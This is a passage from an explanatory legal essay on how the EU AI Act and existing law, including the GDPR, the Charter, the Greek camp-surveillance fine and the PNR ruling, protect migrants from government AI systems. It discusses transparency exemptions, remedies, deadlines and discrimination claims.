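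This protection has limits. The duty may not apply to a surveillance tower that spots people near a border, because the tower may not make or support a decision about any of them in particular. Visa applicants are usually abroad, but the Act's list of those it covers includes affected people "located in the Union". Statewatch objects that this leaves out many of the people whom the EU's own systems target. The ministry is in the EU and must meet its duties as a deployer, but it is unclear whether an applicant in Dakar could enforce them.

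An individual notice is also a poor substitute for a public register. It covers only one case and need not include who made the software or which groups the software might harm. A lawyer would have to compare many refusals to find a pattern that an impact assessment might have predicted.

### Evasion and supervision

During the trilogue, *AI Act: No EU loopholes for migrants’ protection!*, by the human rights network EuroMed Rights, argued against special treatment for these authorities. The network wanted stricter rules for policing and migration than for other areas because the authorities have so much power over the people they monitor. Legislators can reply that disclosure could help people evade checks, and that supervisory authorities can still see what is withheld from the public.

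The worry about evasion is reasonable for a system's data and operating logic. If applicants learned that a recently opened bank account lowered their score, some would borrow an older one. Welfare applicants could do the same, yet the Act requires a public description of the software that scores them. Terrorism and people smuggling may justify more caution at the border, but it's hard to see how the supplier's name, or a summary of whom the system might harm, would help anyone get past a check. Legislators could have exempted only the operating logic and the instructions from publication.

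Supervisory access is a real safeguard for systems the Act covers, but not for those under the national security exclusion. It also depends on a supervisor choosing to examine a particular system. Complaints and press reports often prompt such investigations, and both are less likely when the public doesn't know which systems are in use.

Prabu and Wisniak describe a successful challenge to government secrecy in Spain. In 2018 the civil society group Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, software that decides who receives help with electricity bills. The government refused, citing national security. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to provide access. The challenge took seven years, and Civio could begin it only because it knew that BOSCO existed.

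National governments could publish more, since Article 49 restricts access to the EU database but does not forbid a national one. The group Danes je nov dan wants Slovenia to list all public sector AI, including systems for policing and national security, in a public register. According to EDRi's *Danes je nov dan*, the group's campaigning has already led to a commitment to create a public AI register.

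## Whether the remaining rules protect people on the move

Legislators' general answer to complaints about missing bans, exemptions and secrecy is that the Act adds to existing law, so a gap in it need not leave anyone unprotected. Under Article 2(7), which the EU reworded in July 2026, EU data protection law still applies to personal data that authorities process in connection with the Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also applies, and most of its rights belong to everyone, not only citizens.

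*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), a review of the academic literature, divides the risks of border AI into three groups: privacy and data protection, discrimination, and fair trial and effective remedies. Existing law seems to help most with privacy and data protection.

### Complaints, explanations and fines

Since the 2026 amendments, an authority writing a fundamental rights impact assessment may copy relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment it has already made under the GDPR, or refer to them. This saves work, but if the earlier assessment is poor, the new one will probably be poor too.

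Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a supervisor about a breach of the Act, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. A refugee organisation can therefore complain without finding an asylum seeker willing to be named. The supervisor has to take the complaint into account, but the article does not oblige it to reach a decision. The GDPR is stronger here, because people can go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint or leaves them without news for three months.

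Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. If a foreign ministry refuses a visa partly because of a low software score, the applicant can ask what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without real human involvement, so Article 86 adds protection when an officer signs the refusal. The article has no exception for migration authorities, which counts against the two-tier argument. But other EU or national laws may restrict the right, and a government could pass such a law for its borders.

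Enforcement is weaker than these rights suggest. The Act lists provisions whose breach can bring fines of up to €15 million, but the list omits both the impact assessment and the right to an explanation. Member states must set the penalties for those breaches themselves, and each state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined. A ministry that skipped its impact assessment might therefore face only whatever penalty its own government chose.

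Equality bodies and similar institutions can also obtain documents about a system. Under the amendments, they make their requests through the Act's supervisors, who must respond without undue delay. This could help someone who suspects discrimination but has only their own refusal letter as evidence.

### The fine over Greek refugee camps

The Greek data protection authority has already applied the GDPR to AI in refugee camps. The Ministry of Migration and Asylum had introduced two systems, Kentauros and Hyperion, in camps on Lesvos, Chios, Samos, Leros and Kos. Kentauros ("Centaur" in English) combines cameras and drones with software that analyses movement and behaviour. Hyperion uses a card and a fingerprint to control entry and exit for asylum seekers, camp staff and visiting NGO workers.

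The Hellenic Data Protection Authority learned of Kentauros at the end of 2021, according to its *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine*. In February 2022 the digital rights group Homo Digitalis and partners including the Hellenic League for Human Rights and HIAS Greece filed a complaint about both systems. The UN refugee agency and a European Parliament committee also wrote to the authority. The Greek investigative outlet Solomon had reported that the ministry designed the systems without the required data protection safeguards, as it recalled in *Heavy fine for the Ministry of Migration's surveillance systems* (2024).

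The authority fined the ministry €175,000 for failing to cooperate properly and for substantially incomplete data protection impact assessments. It also found serious shortcomings in the ministry's compliance with other parts of the GDPR and gave it three months to correct them. The complainants announced the decision on 3 April 2024, about 26 months after their complaint. Homo Digitalis' *The Hellenic Data Protection Authority fines the Ministry of Migration and Asylum* (2024) calls the fine the largest penalty ever imposed on a Greek public body.

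This is good evidence for the legislators' reply. The authority enforced asylum seekers' rights before the AI Act was in force, and it did not have to decide whether either system was high-risk. The second point could matter for Hyperion, since the Act is generally more lenient towards systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

But the decision came late. The authority's announcement mentions no order to switch the systems off, and it is not known what the ministry changed after the three months. The fine concerned the impact assessments and the lack of cooperation, not whether a government may use behaviour analysis on people in a closed camp. The AI Act would have required another assessment, but the ministry had already failed to complete the one the GDPR required.

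### The ruling on air passengers

The Charter can also restrict a technology that the Act allows. Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines give booking data to national units, which search it for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The units compare the data with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", such as a suspicious combination of route and payment method. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the system, and the Court of Justice ruled on 21 June 2022.

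The Court kept the directive but interpreted it narrowly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. Those databases must be based on non-discriminatory factors and relate to serious crime connected with air travel. The Court also held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change the assessment "without human intervention or review". It reasoned that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the result effectively.

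The Court's judgment goes further than the AI Act, which classes the risk assessment of individual travellers as high-risk but does not exclude any particular technique. Read broadly, the judgment comes close to banning machine learning from passenger screening. It could also be read more narrowly, as excluding only systems that keep changing while in use. A screening unit could then train a model on past cases, have an officer approve it and leave it unchanged. The Court's concern about unexplained results would apply to many of those models too, which favours the broad reading.

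The judgment concerns police screening of air passengers, not visas or asylum. It may well matter for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa, because ETIAS also compares people with risk indicators set in advance. A court would find it harder to apply the same reasoning to software that helps an official assess an asylum claim, because no law requires such software to use criteria set in advance.

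The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) bars states from processing data on all flights within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Flights from outside the EU do not have this protection, which is why *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), a response by the digital rights network EDRi, was largely critical.

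Neither this case nor the Greek one began with an affected person acting alone. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* examines how the Ligue, as an organisation, brought the question before the Court. Existing law can protect people on the move, but in practice this seems to require a group with lawyers, time and enough information to know what to challenge.

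### When protection begins

The amending regulation that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The delay covers every area in Annex III, so job applicants and students have to wait as long as asylum seekers for the duties to apply.

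| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Complaints and, formally, the right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new systems in the Annex III areas |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act's requirements for older AI in the EU's large databases |

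The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendments did not change this date. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the provision that classes border AI as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, an applicant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems, but a ministry would have a good reason to refuse an explanation.

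Older systems get more time to comply, and the amendments define "older" broadly. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a visa-scoring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A ministry that buys its copy in 2029 would have until August 2030 to comply. This gives companies a reason to get products onto the market before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns after it, even when a redesign would make the product safer.

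The last date in the table applies to AI components of large EU databases that were in service before 2 August 2027. Access Now names three of these databases: Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints; the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts; and ETIAS. Rinaldi and Teo (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, argue that the late deadline "indirectly introduces a two-tiered application of human rights". They compare it with an August 2027 deadline for other AI systems already in operation.

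That comparison exaggerates the difference. Other public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply, only five months before the deadline for the databases. Older high-risk systems not intended for public authorities may never have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The more important difference is that an ordinary system loses its extra time after a significant change, whereas Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives no such condition for the databases. The EU could overhaul the AI in Eurodac in 2028 and apparently still have until the end of 2030 to comply. In the meantime, data protection law and the Article 5 bans apply to the databases.

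### Whether the Act discriminates against migrants

Critics disagree about what kind of inequality the Act creates. Rinaldi and Teo see border AI as supporting a system in which refugees and migrants have weaker rights than EU citizens. Ibsais (2025), in *AI at the Borders*, a student note in a law journal, goes further, claiming that the Act's exemptions discriminate directly and indirectly, contrary to Article 21 of the Charter.

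Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. The Act's exceptions depend instead on an authority's area of work. A French citizen and a Senegalese visitor who walk past the same border camera fall under the same rules, and a refugee who applies for housing benefit gets the same protection as any other applicant. Many of the exceptions also cover the police, who mostly deal with residents.

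Almost everyone who applies for a visa or asylum is from outside the EU, so critics can reply that this distinction means little in those cases. That does not settle the legal question, because the Court of Justice interprets the Charter's separate ban on nationality discrimination as protecting EU citizens from discrimination by other member states, not as entitling non-EU nationals to equal treatment with EU citizens. Ibsais therefore has to show discrimination by race, ethnic origin or religion.

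For this Ibsais relies on *CHEZ*, a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that placed meters out of reach in districts where mostly Roma people lived. The Court of Justice held that the practice could be direct discrimination, even though it also affected neighbours who weren't Roma. But there was evidence that the company chose the districts because it associated them with Roma residents. Ibsais offers no comparable evidence about why legislators wrote the Act's exceptions.

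Indirect discrimination is a better fit, because it covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, the European Court of Human Rights found indirect discrimination where tests had placed a disproportionate number of Roma children in special schools. It accepted statistics as evidence and did not require proof of intent. Border control could produce a similar pattern because it already sorts people by nationality and free movement rights. La Spina (2026), in *La metamorfosis "inteligente" de las fronteras y su alcance ambivalente*, explains that people with EU free movement rights get a minimum check, while nationals of other countries get a thorough one backed by large databases. An exception that weakens the rules for border AI will therefore affect those nationals more.

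A court would still ask whether each exception is justified. Ibsais cites studies that find little or no link between immigration and violent crime. These studies undermine the idea that migrants in general are dangerous. But governments also control borders to enforce conditions of entry, and the worry about evasion could justify some of the secrecy.

Ibsais is wrong that the Act ignores algorithmic bias. Providers that train AI models for high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, and the 2026 amendments also let deployers, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for it. A foreign ministry could now test whether its visa software gives lower scores to a particular ethnic group. The new provision does not require this test, although the results would be the kind of evidence a discrimination claim needs.

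Discrimination law may also miss some of the harm. Rinaldi and Teo point out that AI can sort people into groups that match no protected characteristic. For example, software might mark down applicants who booked late, through a small agency, on an unusual route, and none of them would know they had been grouped together. Rinaldi and Teo also criticise the Act for treating refugees too much like other travellers. It places tools for both in the same high-risk category, though states have special duties to refugees, above all not to send them back to danger. Meeting this objection would require stricter rules for tools used on refugees than for those used on other travellers.

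### Whether equal rules would be enough

Fathallah argues that a focus on particular exceptions misses how border AI causes harm. The systems need large amounts of data, which migrants can hardly refuse to give. Their predictions let authorities send patrols to a route before anyone has set out on it. The systems also need constant testing, often on people at the EU's southern borders who may suffer irreversible harm if a system fails.

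If the Greek ministry had published an excellent impact assessment of Kentauros and explained every automated alert, residents would have been better informed and better able to complain, but the cameras would still have watched them in a camp they could not freely leave. Equal rules would leave much of this harm in place, as well as much of the harm from forecasts that help a government keep people from claiming asylum.

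Fathallah's argument is less convincing as an account of border AI in general. Forecasts can also help authorities receive people, so prediction alone does not explain the harm. Fathallah also treats some gaps as larger than they are. Facial recognition at borders falls outside the Article 5 ban, but data protection law already covers it and the high-risk duties will too. Migration authorities may register their real-world tests out of public view, but they must still meet other conditions for testing.

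The air passenger judgment also shows that law can restrict how a technology works. The Court excluded systems that change their own criteria because they would make it harder for passengers to challenge the result. Legislators could take the same approach to lie detectors or to forecasts that help authorities stop people from seeking asylum.

Fathallah mostly recommends changes to the rules: a higher risk classification for predictive systems, no transparency exemptions for migration authorities, and guaranteed redress. Only the proposed right to opt out of data collection, where appropriate, clearly goes beyond equal treatment, since EU citizens cannot normally refuse a passport check either. This right would be hard to apply at a border, where the authorities need to know who is entering, but easier to apply to an experimental system they do not need for that purpose, such as a lie detector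 being tested.
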